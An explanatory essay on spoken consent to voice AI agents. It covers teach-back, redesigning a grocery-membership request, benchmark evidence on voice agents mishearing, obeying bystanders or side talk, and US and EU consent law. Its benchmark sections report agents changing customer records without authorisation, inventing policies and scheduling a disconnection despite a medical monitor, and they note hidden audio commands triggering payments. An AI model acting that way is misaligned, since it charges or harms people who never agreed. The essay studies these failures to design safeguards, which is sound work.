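The evidence from surgery is weaker. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), by Fink and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at seven American veterans' hospitals. All the patients went through the same computer-based consent process, and half also had to explain the main points back. *Patient Perceptions of Surgical Informed Consent*, a later analysis of the trial, adds that these patients could not sign until they did this satisfactorily. The patients who explained the points back had an average comprehension score of 71.4 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the others.

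A gain of about three points is disappointing for a procedure in which patients could not sign until they had explained the essentials correctly. The gain was possibly small because teach-back covered only those essentials, while the questionnaire had more than twenty questions. If so, teach-back may work well for the few facts it covers and do little for the rest. That would matter less for a grocery membership, which has only a few essential facts.

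*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve consent to medical research. Only three tested people and gave them feedback, and only one of those produced a statistically significant improvement. In that study, older volunteers who repeated a quiz until they got it right, up to three times, scored 89 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others. The other two raised scores by about ten points, but their groups were so small that the gains could have been due to chance.

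The review found stronger evidence for improving the explanation itself. In Nishimura and colleagues' pooled results, better-written consent forms and longer discussions both significantly improved understanding, although many individual form revisions made little difference. An agent should therefore make its request clear before it checks whether the cook has understood it.

An agent could use teach-back more consistently than doctors do, because a company could program it to do so for every new subscription. Seely and colleagues cite a study in which trainee doctors thought they used teach-back 60 per cent of the time but used it 2.5 per cent of the time. The agent would also have to judge the replies, accepting "about thirteen bucks a month" and noticing that "it stops after the trial" is wrong.

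### Rewriting the pasta request

The original request took about eleven seconds at 156 words a minute. The estimates below use the same speed and leave out pauses.

The first change is to ask about the groceries and the membership separately. The agent could begin, "About your groceries. They come to 84 dollars, with shop-brand tomatoes instead of the ones you chose. Is that all right?" The opening words give the cook a moment to start listening before the important details. Naming the tomatoes lets the cook object to them, which "one item was substituted" didn't. This version takes about eight seconds, four and a half more than the grocery part of the original. "Yes" is a good enough answer, because the cook expected a bill and agreeing to this question can't start a subscription.

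The membership needs its own question, with the cost and duration first. If the shop also has a slot tomorrow that doesn't require membership, the agent could say, "I have one more question. It costs 12.99 a month, until you cancel, to join the delivery membership and keep today's slot. The first 30 days are free. Tomorrow's slot needs no membership. You can say 'join' or 'tomorrow'."

Stating the price before the free trial adds no time and makes listeners less likely to think the offer is simply free. Saying "until you cancel" takes about a second and corrects the most likely misunderstanding, that the membership ends with the trial.

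Refusing is now as easy as agreeing. Each answer is one word and gets the groceries delivered, and the two words sound nothing alike. If the cook says nothing, or just "yeah", the agent should not start the membership. If there were no other slot, the agent would have to say so and offer to keep the groceries in the basket. That alternative would be less attractive, but the cook would know what it was.

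If the cook says "join", the agent can read the answer back and explain how to withdraw: "I heard 'join'. To undo it at any time, say 'cancel my delivery membership'." That takes about five and a half seconds. It lets the cook correct a misheard answer. It also meets the experts' requirements on withdrawal, provided the command works and doesn't lead to a long argument about staying.

To use teach-back, the agent would ask before starting the membership, "I want to check I explained that clearly. What happens after the 30 days?" The question and a short reply, such as "I start paying thirteen dollars a month", take about eight seconds. If the cook says "It ends", the agent has found the mistake before the cook is charged.

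| Change | Added seconds |
|---|---|
| Ask about the groceries separately and name the tomatoes | 4.5 |
| Announce a second question | 1 |
| Put the price first and say that it continues until the cook cancels | 1.5 |
| Describe the alternative and offer two clear answers | 3 |
| Read back the answer and explain how to cancel | 5.5 |
| Ask the cook to explain the terms, and hear the reply | 8 |

Together, the changes turn an eleven-second request into an exchange of about 35 seconds. The first four take ten seconds and matter most, because they give the cook a real choice and the facts needed to make it. The read-back is worthwhile whenever the agent is about to start a recurring charge. Teach-back is harder to justify if cancelling really is easy, because a mistake would cost little. It makes more sense for a year's contract or a payment the cook can't get back.

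None of this makes the request easier for a cook to take in while holding a pot. The membership question alone lasts more than thirteen seconds, longer than the entire original request, so the agent should wait to ask it until the cook has put the pot down.

Some information takes too long to say aloud. The agent could take two or three seconds to add that the membership costs about 156 dollars a year, but reading out a basket of forty items would take minutes, and the refund policy would take even longer. On a screen, the cook could skip to the one line that mattered, such as the ingredients of a substituted sauce, or compare two memberships side by side. When they can only listen, they have to know what to ask. An agent that answers questions accurately can partly make up for this, and it can send the full terms to the cook's phone, but the cook won't be reading them when the agent says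 "join" or "tomorrow".

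## Whether the machine heard a yes, and from whom

In May 2018 a couple in Portland, Oregon, were talking at home about hardwood floors when their Amazon Echo recorded part of the conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The employee rang from Seattle and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 361* dates the event to 11 May. Amazon's explanation, which Pullen (2018) reprints in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation*, describes four mistakes in a row:

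1. The Echo woke up because a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa".
2. Alexa took what the couple said next as a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. It took more of their conversation as a name in the customer's contact list, and asked aloud whether that name was right.
4. It took yet more of their conversation as the word "right".

This procedure looks careful, since Alexa asked who the message was for, read the name back and waited for an answer. But WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* reports that the couple did not know the Echo was listening, so presumably they noticed neither question. Every answer Alexa acted on came from the same conversation that had activated it by mistake.

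Amazon called this string of events unlikely, but the first mistake made the other three more likely. Four independent mistakes, each with a one in a hundred chance, would occur together once in a hundred million times. Here, once the Echo had woken by mistake, nothing the couple said next was meant for it, and people in conversation keep talking and often say "right". A spoken confirmation can therefore fail for the same reason as the command it is supposed to check. A button on a phone would have been a better check, because background talk can't trigger it.

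An agent can misjudge a spoken yes in several ways. It may respond to speech meant for someone else, take an answer from the wrong person, mishear the words, treat a "yeah" that only means "I'm listening" as agreement, or act before the speaker has finished changing their mind.

### Speech meant for someone else

The Portland case had precedents. According to WHYY, a man in North Carolina said in 2017 that his Echo had sent 20 seconds of his conversation to his insurance agent. A Burger King advertisement containing the words "OK Google" made Google Home devices read out a description of the Whopper. In 2016 an NPR radio story about the Echo included sample commands, and a few listeners' devices obeyed them, including one that reset a thermostat. These anecdotes show that false activations happen, but not how often.

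A wake word limits the problem, but when people don't have to repeat it, the software has to judge whether each new sentence is addressed to it. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, report that early detectors relying on a single type of evidence had *equal error rates* of 9 to 20 per cent. A detector with a rate of 9 per cent, for example, can be tuned so that it misses 9 per cent of real commands and wrongly accepts 9 per cent of other speech.

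Even at the better error rate of 9 per cent, most of the sentences a detector accepts could be mistakes. Suppose a family says twenty sentences to one another for every one they say to the agent. The detector would wrongly accept almost two of the twenty and would usually accept the real command, so about two thirds of the sentences it accepted would be mistakes.

Newer models can process the sound directly, which ought to help, but many make little use of it. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) introduces VGBench, a test in which a model can use a tool, answer in words or stay silent. In 395 of the recordings, one person says two sentences in a row, one to the assistant and one to somebody nearby. Six models with no special training responded to just the sentence meant for the assistant in 32 to 41 per cent of these recordings. Some tended to act on whichever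 sentence came first, and others on whichever came last.

In another 223 recordings, people talk to themselves. They plan, express regret or quote someone else, using words that would be a command in another context. A cook might mutter, "I should have just joined the membership." The right response is always silence. The best of the six models, Gemini-3.8-flash, stayed silent 68.6 per cent of the time, and the worst 1 per cent.

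### An answer from the wrong person

Sometimes the speaker is talking to the agent but has no right to give the order. WHYY recalls a six-year-old who asked Alexa for a dollhouse and received one that cost 170 dollars. Alexa correctly detected that she was talking to it and identified her command.

Zhang and colleagues used 400 pairs of recordings to test whether models obey the person who started the session and ignore bystanders. In one recording of each pair, the person who starts the session also gives a command. In the other, a bystander gives the command in the same words from farther away. None of the six untrained models ignored more than 14 per cent of the bystanders' commands, and the one that reached 14 per cent chose the right tool for the first speaker only about half the time. Another model, Step-Audio-R1.1, chose the right tool for the first speaker 96 per cent of the time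 but ignored the bystander in only 1 per cent of cases.

Training can fix much of this. After Zhang and colleagues trained one of the models on similar examples, it ignored 91.3 per cent of commands from distant bystanders, up from none, and still chose the right tool for every nearby command from the legitimate speaker. But the training barely helped when people were talking to themselves. The model stayed silent for 52 per cent of those recordings, compared with 50 per cent before.

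The bystander test used synthetic voices and treats distance alone as a reason to stay silent. Accordingly, the trained model ignored 60 per cent of the legitimate speaker's commands when they sounded far away. That rule makes sense for smart glasses, whose wearer is always close to the microphone, but it would work badly for a kitchen speaker, because the cook may be across the room.

### The wrong words

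*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve voice agents on 213 customer-service scenarios for an airline, a healthcare employer and an IT help desk. A simulated caller spoke to each agent, which could look up and change records. Seven of the agents were cascades, which work from a transcript. The best speech recogniser among them correctly transcribed nearly all the important details, such as names, dates and booking codes. The others got between 59 and 78 per cent right. Cascades that transcribed these details better also completed more tasks, although seven systems are too few to show how strong the link is in general.

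When the simulated caller had a French accent, the cascades completed an average of 10 percentage points fewer tasks, and the worst-affected system completed 17 points fewer. Coffee-shop noise also lowered their completion rate by about 10 points, and the accent and noise together lowered it by 19. The accent caused no significant loss of accuracy in the three systems that process speech directly. Bogavelli and colleagues used only one French-accented voice, so part of the difference may come from that voice. The result is also little evidence about other accents, children or people with speech impairments. Companies still have reason to test spoken consent with many kinds of speaker, because a customer whose speech the system handles badly is likely to have more trouble both agreeing and refusing.

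An agent can also say the wrong thing. In the same tests, one system repeatedly pronounced the airport code LAX as "LEX", and another left one digit out when reading a ten-digit number aloud. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that a caller cannot detect a wrong code from context. If an agent has a charge of 94 dollars on record but says "84", the cook can listen closely and say yes without having agreed to the actual charge.

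### A "yeah" that doesn't mean yes

Long before AI agents, American regulators distinguished a "yeah" that authorises a telephone sale from one that only acknowledges what the seller said. The FTC's guidance for telemarketers, *Who Must Comply with the Amended TSR?*, explains what a recording must show before a seller can take certain kinds of payment. If the seller asks a general question such as "Do you understand all the terms of the sale?", an "uh-huh" or "yeah" is not enough to demonstrate authorisation.

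Tone can reverse the meaning of an answer. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents VoxParity, a test in which the words stay the same but the sound of the call changes what the agent should do. In one call, a shop offers a warranty and the customer replies sarcastically, "Oh absolutely, add that on." The agent should record a refusal. Thirteen of the systems identified the sarcasm when asked about it separately, but all thirteen started signing the customer up for the warranty.

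VoxParity has 183 scenarios, covering 14 sectors, in which the sound of a call can signal the need for a protective step. For example, a child's voice places a bet, or a second voice in the background tells the caller what to say. Mangla tested 28 systems from 11 companies. When the sound called for a protective step, the systems carried out the routine request anyway 41 per cent of the time. On ordinary calls, they took an unnecessary protective step 12 per cent of the time. About twenty volunteers played the same scenarios as a game. They missed a needed step 18 per cent of the time and took an unnecessary one 21 per cent of the time. The volunteers had the advantage of knowing that the voice mattered, but unlike the systems, they didn't see the company's written policy.

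In one scenario, an electricity customer clearly agrees to a disconnection on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Under the rules Mangla applied, the company should put the disconnection on hold, because someone in the house may depend on the equipment. Twenty of the 28 systems scheduled it, and none applied the hold. The four best-performing systems all identified the monitor when asked, but three still scheduled the disconnection.

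Mangla also checked whether hearing the call made any difference. The 23 systems that could take both audio and text received the call in each form, with an exact transcript as the text, and Mangla measured how much better each system acted with the audio. A system passed if it gained more from the audio than a pipeline whose language model reads only text, and 11 did. This is a sensible test because it doesn't reward a system for choosing well on the words alone.

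The systems' mistakes also depended on how the caller felt. When the four leading systems had recognised panic, gasping or another sign of acute alarm, they went ahead with the routine request only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for quieter states such as confusion, resignation or slurred speech. A distracted cook is more likely to sound vague than panicked. Part of the remedy may be simple. Some scenarios lacked an explicit rule about what to do if the caller sounds a certain way, and adding one raised correct actions by 17 percentage points in the two models Mangla tried.

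These results come mostly from synthetic speech, nearly all of it in one voice, and Mangla decided what the rules required in each call, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real customers. The medical monitor case is still hard to dismiss, because the systems could report the sound but acted as if it made no difference.

Systems can also miss a genuine yes. In Bogavelli and colleagues' tests, five of the seven cascades often went silent after a reply of fewer than five words, such as "Yes, that's correct". One did this after a short yes, no or OK in about one in six of 1,065 conversations. An agent that asks the cook to say "join" or "tomorrow" needs testing on these short answers. Missing one will annoy the cook, but that is better than starting a membership nobody asked for.

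### Acting too soon

A customer giving a house number for a delivery might say, "Fifty, sorry, fifteen." An agent that acts on "fifty" will send the parcel to the wrong house, even though it transcribed that word correctly.

Latif and colleagues simulated requests of this kind. When a simulated agent acted as soon as it seemed to have enough information, it acted on the words the speaker went on to correct in 38.6 per cent of the high-risk requests that contained a correction. When it waited for the end of the sentence before any high-risk action, the figure fell to 2.4 per cent, and the average delay across all requests rose by 0.44 seconds. That is a good trade if real speech resembles the simulation. But waiting for the end of a sentence won't help a cook who says "yeah", puts down the pot, and says "no, hang on" three seconds later.

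Some agents act without waiting for an answer. In EVA-Bench, an AI judge found at least one breach of the company's policy in 61 per cent of conversations. Common breaches included inventing a policy and changing a customer's records without explicit authorisation. The 61 per cent covers all types of breach, so it doesn't show how many conversations lacked consent. Better speech recognition would not help when the agent never asked for permission.

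### A separate step for deciding

Latif and colleagues argue that voice agents have become much better at recognising speech than at deciding what to do about it. They cite the customer-service benchmark τ-Voice, where a text agent completed 85 per cent of the tasks and voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent, even with clean audio. They list six decisions an agent must make, explicitly or not, with an example of how each can go wrong.

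| Decision | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Whether to act at all | A television says "Order more milk" and the agent orders it |
| Whom to follow | A guest says "Unlock the door" and the agent unlocks it |
| What the person said | The agent takes "fifteen" as "fifty" |
| Which evidence to trust | Two tools disagree and the agent picks one blindly |
| When to act | The agent acts on "fifty" before hearing "sorry, fifteen" |
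| Whether the action is safe | A command hidden in the audio triggers a payment |

In most current designs, the model that interprets the speech also issues the command. Latif and colleagues would let that model only propose an action. Separate software would then choose whether to act, wait, ask a question or stay silent. The choice would depend on how likely it is that the speech was meant for the agent, whether the voice matches the user's, how clear the words were, whether the tools agree, whether the speaker has finished, and how risky the action is. Under one of their rules, the software asks a question before a risky action if the speech was plainly meant for the agent but only moderately clear.

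They tried this on smart-glasses recordings of 582 examples of side talk and 500 valid requests. They tuned the software on 30 per cent of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

| Who decides | Side talk acted on | Valid requests served |
|---|---|---|
| The audio model alone | 41.2% | 88.4% |
| The same model, told to reason about who is talking to whom | 19.4% | 84.7% |
| Separate decision software | 7.9% | 84.6% |

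The last row shows one version of the software. All the versions that took addressedness into account acted on 7 to 10 per cent of side talk and served 83 to 85 per cent of valid requests. When the software had to judge addressedness from a transcript, without the sound, it acted on 21.6 per cent of side talk, because people say much the same things to each other as they do to an agent.

The figures for valid requests depend on the generous assumption that every clarifying question gets a useful answer. If only four in five do, the version in the table serves 79 per cent of valid requests. The software also questioned the speaker in about a quarter of valid requests, and it interrupted people who weren't talking to it in more than a third of the side-talk recordings.

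The recordings contain no answers to the software's questions, so Latif and colleagues counted a question during side talk as a nuisance and never as a step towards a wrong action. In Portland in 2018, however, Alexa asked two questions during side talk and took the background conversation as the answer to both. If the software took a stray "yeah" as the answer to one in ten of its questions, the share of side talk it acted on would rise by more than three percentage points. The reduction from 41 per cent would still be large, but smaller than the table suggests.

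Two of the design's claims are supported only by simulation. One is that waiting for corrections helps. The other is that an agent identifies the request more accurately if it gives more weight to tools that are reliable in the current conditions. In the simulation, this weighting raised accuracy from 83.5 to 88.9 per cent. Latif and colleagues treat both claims as hypotheses until someone tests them on real recordings.

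The recorded tests used three fairly small open models, but Mangla's results suggest that stronger models might also need the extra step. Mangla estimated that recognising every sound perfectly would add only 0.04 to the scores of the four leading systems in VoxParity, on a scale from 0 to 1, while always choosing the right action given what they already recognised would add 0.28. That doesn't prove that the remedy has to be separate software, and Zhang and colleagues' training worked better than the software at ignoring bystanders (91.3 per cent against 65.8). Latif and colleagues reply that a model trained to ignore bystanders still doesn't assess how risky an action is, and that designers could use its output as one input to the decision.

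### How sure an agent can be

An agent acts rightly on a spoken command only if three things are all true: the speaker was talking to the agent, the speaker was someone allowed to give the order, and the agent got the words right. Call the probabilities of these *a*, *s* and *w*. All three can't be true together more often than any one of them is true, so

P(all three) ≤ the smallest of *a*, *s* and *w*.

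Latif and colleagues call this the *evidence bound*. It holds whether or not the three are related. If an agent is 99 per cent sure of the words but only 60 per cent sure that the cook was talking to it, it can be at most 60 per cent sure that it should act. Improving the transcription from 99 to 100 per cent would not raise that limit.

If the three are independent, the probability that all are true is *a* × *s* × *w*. With each at 0.95, the product is about 0.86, so an agent that looks reliable on every separate measure would still make a mistake about one time in seven. If they are not independent, the probability could be anywhere from 0.85, if the three kinds of error never occur together, to 0.95, if they always do. Whether 0.86 is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, and it is more acceptable for playing a song than for starting a subscription.

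The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. Speech models are often overconfident, and a voice match identifies the speaker without showing what that person is allowed to authorise.

A similar calculation shows when a confirmation helps. Suppose an agent is 60 per cent sure that someone is talking to it, asks "right?", and detects the word "right", which a real user would say 90 per cent of the time. If the agent would also detect "right" in background conversation half the time, it should now be only 73 per cent sure that someone is talking to it. If it would do so one time in a hundred, it should be 99 per cent sure. The calculation supports asking people to say something distinctive, such as "join the membership", before an agent does anything expensive.

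### A yes the machine heard perfectly

Suppose that recognition is perfect. The cook holds the account, was talking to the agent, and meant "yeah" as an answer. The agent got every word right and waited long enough for a correction. Then *a*, *s* and *w* are all 1, and the agent can be certain that the cook said yes.

Even a correctly heard yes doesn't establish what the cook thought they were agreeing to. Their consent is informed only if they also took in the question, so the probability of informed consent can't be higher than the probability that they did. If there is only an even chance that the cook caught the monthly price over the noise of the tap, there is at most an even chance that they knowingly agreed to it, however good the microphone is.

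Someone who missed part of the question may still sound sure of their answer. A cook who caught only "84 dollars" and "OK?" can say "yeah" cheerfully and without hesitation because they think the question was about groceries. If the cook later disputed the membership, the recording would contain a clearly spoken price followed by a clear yes.

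## How the law treats a spoken yes

If the cook disputed the membership, a recording of a clear price followed by a clear "yeah" would help the shop. Most legal systems accept spoken agreements, such as an order for coffee, and require writing only for particular kinds of contract. In most American states, a seller generally needs a signed record to enforce a sale of goods for 500 dollars or more. The cook's order, at 84 dollars, is well below that.

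English and American courts generally judge an agreement by how it would look to a reasonable person on the other side. If a reasonable shopkeeper would take the cook's answer as a yes, the cook has usually made a contract, even if they were thinking only about the pasta. The main exception is a mistake the shopkeeper knew about, since a shopkeeper can't normally hold customers to terms they are known to have misheard.

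A court applying this test could find a contract even though the cook had understood very little. Lawmakers have added safeguards where sellers tend to hurry people, or where the two sides often dispute later what was agreed. Some of these rules help prove that the person said yes, some make sure the person has the facts, some delay the effect of the yes, and some let the person undo it. Most of them predate AI agents, and they differ from country to country.

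### Agreeing to buy and agreeing to share data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication that a person agrees to the use of their personal data. People can give consent through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so a spoken yes can qualify.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied this definition to voice assistants in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). Under the guidelines, a company doesn't need GDPR consent to process a request such as "order my groceries", because it can't carry out the request without processing it, and can rely on its contract with the user instead. The guidelines also warn against confusing agreement to a contract with consent under the GDPR. Whether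 the cook owes 12.99 a month is therefore a question for contract and consumer law.

The company does need consent if it wants to use the order to build an advertising profile. If it seeks consent for several purposes, it must ask about each one separately.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or a voiceprint that identifies them. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using such data unless an exception applies, such as *explicit* consent. According to the EDPB, an assistant that identifies people by voice needs their explicit consent and must offer them another way to identify themselves. To pick out the right speaker, it may also have to analyse the voices of guests who have not consented. The EDPB therefore suggests using voice identification only when the user starts it. For example, the assistant could ask "do you wish to be identified" and wait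 for a positive answer.

The EDPB considers it highly unlikely that an accidental activation could count as valid consent, and recommends that companies delete the resulting recordings as soon as they find them. By that standard, the Portland couple whose Echo sent out their conversation had not given valid consent.

Some of these rules may change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying data protection law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). One proposal would make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again about cookies (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, so the existing rules still applied.

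### Proving the yes

Article 7 of the GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to prove that people gave it. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026) confirms that people can give even explicit consent during a phone call, by pressing a button or clearly saying yes, as long as the company can prove it.

American telemarketing law is more detailed about what the proof must contain. The eCFR's *Telemarketing Sales Rule*, the current text on the government's website of federal regulations, requires "express verifiable authorization" for payments that lack the legal protections of ordinary credit and debit cards. A spoken authorisation is enough if the seller records it. But the recording must show that the customer agreed to pay and also that they received the following information:

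- an accurate description of the goods or services
- the number of payments, their dates and their amounts
- the customer's name and which account will pay
- a telephone number for questions
- the date of the authorisation

Sellers must also keep a copy of the request, as the customer heard it, for five years. This is sensible because a recording of "yeah" without the question would prove very little.

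For one kind of sale, American regulators have gone further and allowed an outside party to verify the customer's consent. From the 1980s, some long-distance telephone companies switched people to their service without permission, a practice known as *slamming*. The FCC's *Protecting Consumers from Unauthorized Carrier Changes and Related Unauthorized Charges* (2025) lists four ways a company can prove that a customer agreed to switch. Three are a signed letter, a call to a toll-free number that records the caller's number, and, for some changes, a procedure set by a state. The fourth is *third-party verification*, a recorded conversation between the customer and an independent verifier. Automated verifiers must let the customer speak to a live person at any point.

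The FCC, which regulates American communications, processed 20,154 slamming complaints in 1998. By July 2025, it had received no complaints that year that described slamming. Verification may have helped, but far fewer people now have a separate long-distance company that could be switched. The FCC has asked whether it still needs the rules. As an alternative to dropping them, it proposes to replace the detailed verification methods with a duty to use "procedures reasonably designed to obtain verification", according to *FCC Proposes Modernizing Slamming and Truth-in-Billing Rules*, a summary by the telecoms consultancy JSI.

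A recorded yes did not always protect a phone company. Fifteen people complained that U.S. Telecom Long Distance had taken over their phone service, and the company replied that it had verification recordings. An FCC division reviewed them and still found against the company, noting that switching to another carrier is different from "merely making changes" to one's service. If a question is vague enough to cover both, a yes doesn't show which one the customer meant. The cook's "OK?" has the same problem because it covers both the groceries and the membership.

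In another case, an FCC division rejected Verizon's verification because the customer had answered by pressing digits on the phone, and the rules required spoken authorisation. Verizon asked for reconsideration. The European regulators accept either speech or a key press, so a key press that could prove consent to the use of health data in Europe could be insufficient for switching phone companies in America.

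American federal law can treat a spoken yes as a signature, because its definition of an electronic signature includes sounds. But the speaker must intend to sign, and a cook who says "yeah" to show that they are listening does not intend to sign anything.

### Improving the yes

The strictest American telemarketing rules cover a sale very like the cook's membership. They apply when a seller already has the customer's payment details and offers a free trial that turns into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels. To show "express informed consent" under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, the seller must get the customer to give at least the last four digits of the account number, obtain their express agreement to be charged on that account, and record the whole transaction.

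Before the customer agrees to pay, the seller must also disclose that charges will start unless the customer acts, what dates they will fall on, and what specific steps will avoid them. An extra sale during the same call counts as a separate transaction, so a customer who agrees to buy groceries has not also agreed to buy a membership.

The agent's request to the cook would fail this test because the agent gave the monthly price but left out the date of the first charge and how to cancel, and never asked for the card digits. Asking for the digits is useful because someone who thinks they are accepting something free may wonder why the seller needs a card number. But people can recite four digits without knowing the price, as they can with Amazon's spoken purchase code. Saying the digits aloud also reveals them to people nearby, a problem the EDPB points out with spoken passwords.

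These rules cover sales by telephone, and a smart speaker is probably not making a telephone call. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 is a closer fit because it covers subscriptions sold over the internet. Before charging a customer under a free trial of this kind, the seller must clearly disclose the important terms and obtain the customer's express informed consent. It must also provide a simple way to stop the charges. The Federal Trade Commission used this law against Amazon, alleging that the company had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case. The allegations concerned screens and buttons, but the Act's basic requirements are not limited to sales made on a screen.

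Some laws require sellers to give customers information in writing. The E-SIGN Act (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) lets sellers send that information electronically if the customer first agrees in a way that reasonably demonstrates they can open the electronic version. Neither speech nor a recording of it counts as an electronic record for this purpose unless another law says otherwise. A seller therefore can't normally satisfy a requirement for written terms by reading them aloud.

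The exclusion concerns only how the seller delivers the information and doesn't make a spoken contract invalid. It would matter to the cook only if another law required the shop to provide the membership terms in writing.

According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), spoken information about data use should be short and clear, and people should be able to hear it again. Companies can supplement it in writing, for instance by sending a link. Replaying the terms would help a cook who missed the beginning, but only if they realised they had missed something.

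### Delaying its effect

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 lets member states require traders who sell by telephone to confirm the offer after the call. The consumer then owes nothing until they have signed the offer or sent written consent. Under such a rule, the cook who said "yeah" at the stove could read the terms after dinner and avoid the membership by ignoring them.

The Telemarketing Sales Rule also allows written confirmation for some payments, but the seller sends it. The seller can post the customer a letter setting out the transaction, then take the money if the customer doesn't respond. Sellers can't use this method for a free trial charged to a stored account, which makes sense because a customer who thinks the trial is simply free has little reason to read the letter.

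American rules for bank debits distinguish between single and repeated payments. For a single debit agreed by phone, Nacha, which governs the main American network for such transfers, lets a company either record the customer's authorisation or send written notice before the payment settles. Repeated debits fall under a federal regulation called Regulation E, which requires a written authorisation that the customer has signed or "similarly authenticated". A recorded voice may count as the signature, because a sound can be one. The regulation also requires the company to give the customer a copy of the authorisation, and reading it aloud isn't enough.

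The cook's membership would need this kind of authorisation if the monthly payment came from a bank account, including by debit card. Regulation E doesn't cover ordinary credit card charges, so the safeguard could depend on which card the cook had stored.

Telemarketing law also bars sellers from calling American homes before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. without prior consent, and the FCC's rules in the eCFR set the same hours. These limits protect people who are asleep, but they allow a call at 6 p.m., when many people are cooking.

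### Undoing it

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A system that let someone consent by speaking but made them search through an app to withdraw would be hard to defend. The EDPB also recommends easy-to-follow voice commands for exercising data rights.

Withdrawing consent to the use of data doesn't cancel a purchase. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone buys a television by voice and later asks the company to delete their data. The company can still keep the minimum it needs as evidence of the sale for tax purposes. Withdrawal also doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

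The customer may be able to cancel the purchase itself without giving a reason during a *cooling-off period*. EU consumers generally have 14 days for contracts made at a distance, including by phone or online. If the trader doesn't tell them about this right, they can have up to 12 more months. Goods that spoil quickly are exempt, so the cook couldn't use this right to return the lettuce.

A 14-day right to withdraw is less useful with a 30-day free trial. For a service, the 14 days normally run from the day of the contract, so the cook's right would end more than two weeks before the first charge. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in 2023, in a case about Sofatutor, a tutoring website that also offered a 30-day free trial. It held that customers normally have only one right to withdraw, at the start, but can withdraw again once the paid period begins if the trader had not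 told them clearly and explicitly that they would have to pay after the free period.

The cook could argue that the price was not clear because the agent said it at the end of an eleven-second request, while the tap was running. The shop would reply that the agent stated both the free period and the price.

In the United States, the federal cooling-off rule gives people three business days to cancel some sales made in their homes or at temporary locations. It was written for door-to-door selling and doesn't cover sales made entirely by phone or online. The rule is therefore unlikely to help someone who approves an agent's purchase while cooking, because the seller isn't in their home. They could still stop a recurring bank debit by telling the bank at least three business days before the payment is due.

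A person switched to a new telephone company without their permission can be entitled to a refund or credit of half of what they paid that company, according to the FCC's *Implementation of the Subscriber Carrier Selection Changes Provisions* (2026).

### Who pays for a mistake

The clearest American rule on mistakes made with automated systems comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. Suppose a customer makes an error while dealing with someone else's *electronic agent*, which means a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The customer can escape the resulting transaction if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also meet three conditions:

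1. They promptly tell the other side about the error and say that they did not intend to be bound.
2. They take reasonable steps to return whatever they received.
3. They have not used it or benefited from it.

The rule best fits slips, such as saying "ten tins" instead of "two tins". A cook who said "yeah" to a child and accidentally started a membership would have a good argument. It is less clear whether the rule covers mishearing the terms. The cook may also have lost the right by accepting delivery in the members' slot, since that was a benefit of the membership.

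If the agent reads the cook's answer back and waits, the shop can argue that it offered a chance to correct the error, even if the cook was too busy to use it. The rule would work better for voice systems if courts asked whether that chance was realistic.

The rule also assumes that the program belongs to the other party, as a shop's ordering system does. But an AI agent may be working for the cook. If the agent mishears the cook's "no" as "yeah" and sends an order that looks normal to the shop, the cook has made no error in dealing with the shop's program.

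Under the U.S. Code, a contract isn't invalid solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law has to determine when an action is attributable. A shop would say that the cook chose the agent and gave it a card. The cook could answer that choosing an agent doesn't mean approving whatever it mishears. The cook might also have a claim against the company that made the agent, depending on the terms of service.

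Banks may face a similar argument. Regulation E limits a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made the transfer. Lawmakers wrote that exception for people, such as a relative who borrows a card and spends too much. Applying it to software would leave customers with less protection from a faulty agent than from a thief.

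When the agent works for the seller, the seller has a harder time avoiding responsibility. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him the wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision concerned a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would also fit a voice agent that says "84 dollars" when the charge on record is 94.

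### The pasta order under these rules

The protection the cook has against an unwanted membership depends on where they live, how they pay and whose agent spoke to them.

| Rule | What it does to the yes | Whether it helps the cook |
|---|---|---|
| US Telemarketing Sales Rule | Proves and improves it | Only if the shop sells the membership in a telephone call that the rule covers |
| US law on online subscriptions | Improves it and makes it easier to undo | Probably, because the order goes through the internet |
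| US rule on repeated bank debits | Proves and delays it | Only if the payments come from a bank account |
| EU option for telephone sales | Delays it | Only in countries that use the option, and perhaps not on a smart speaker |
| EU right to withdraw | Undoes it | Yes, but perhaps only before the first charge |
| US rule on electronic errors | Undoes it | Perhaps, if the agent is the shop's and gave no chance to correct the error |

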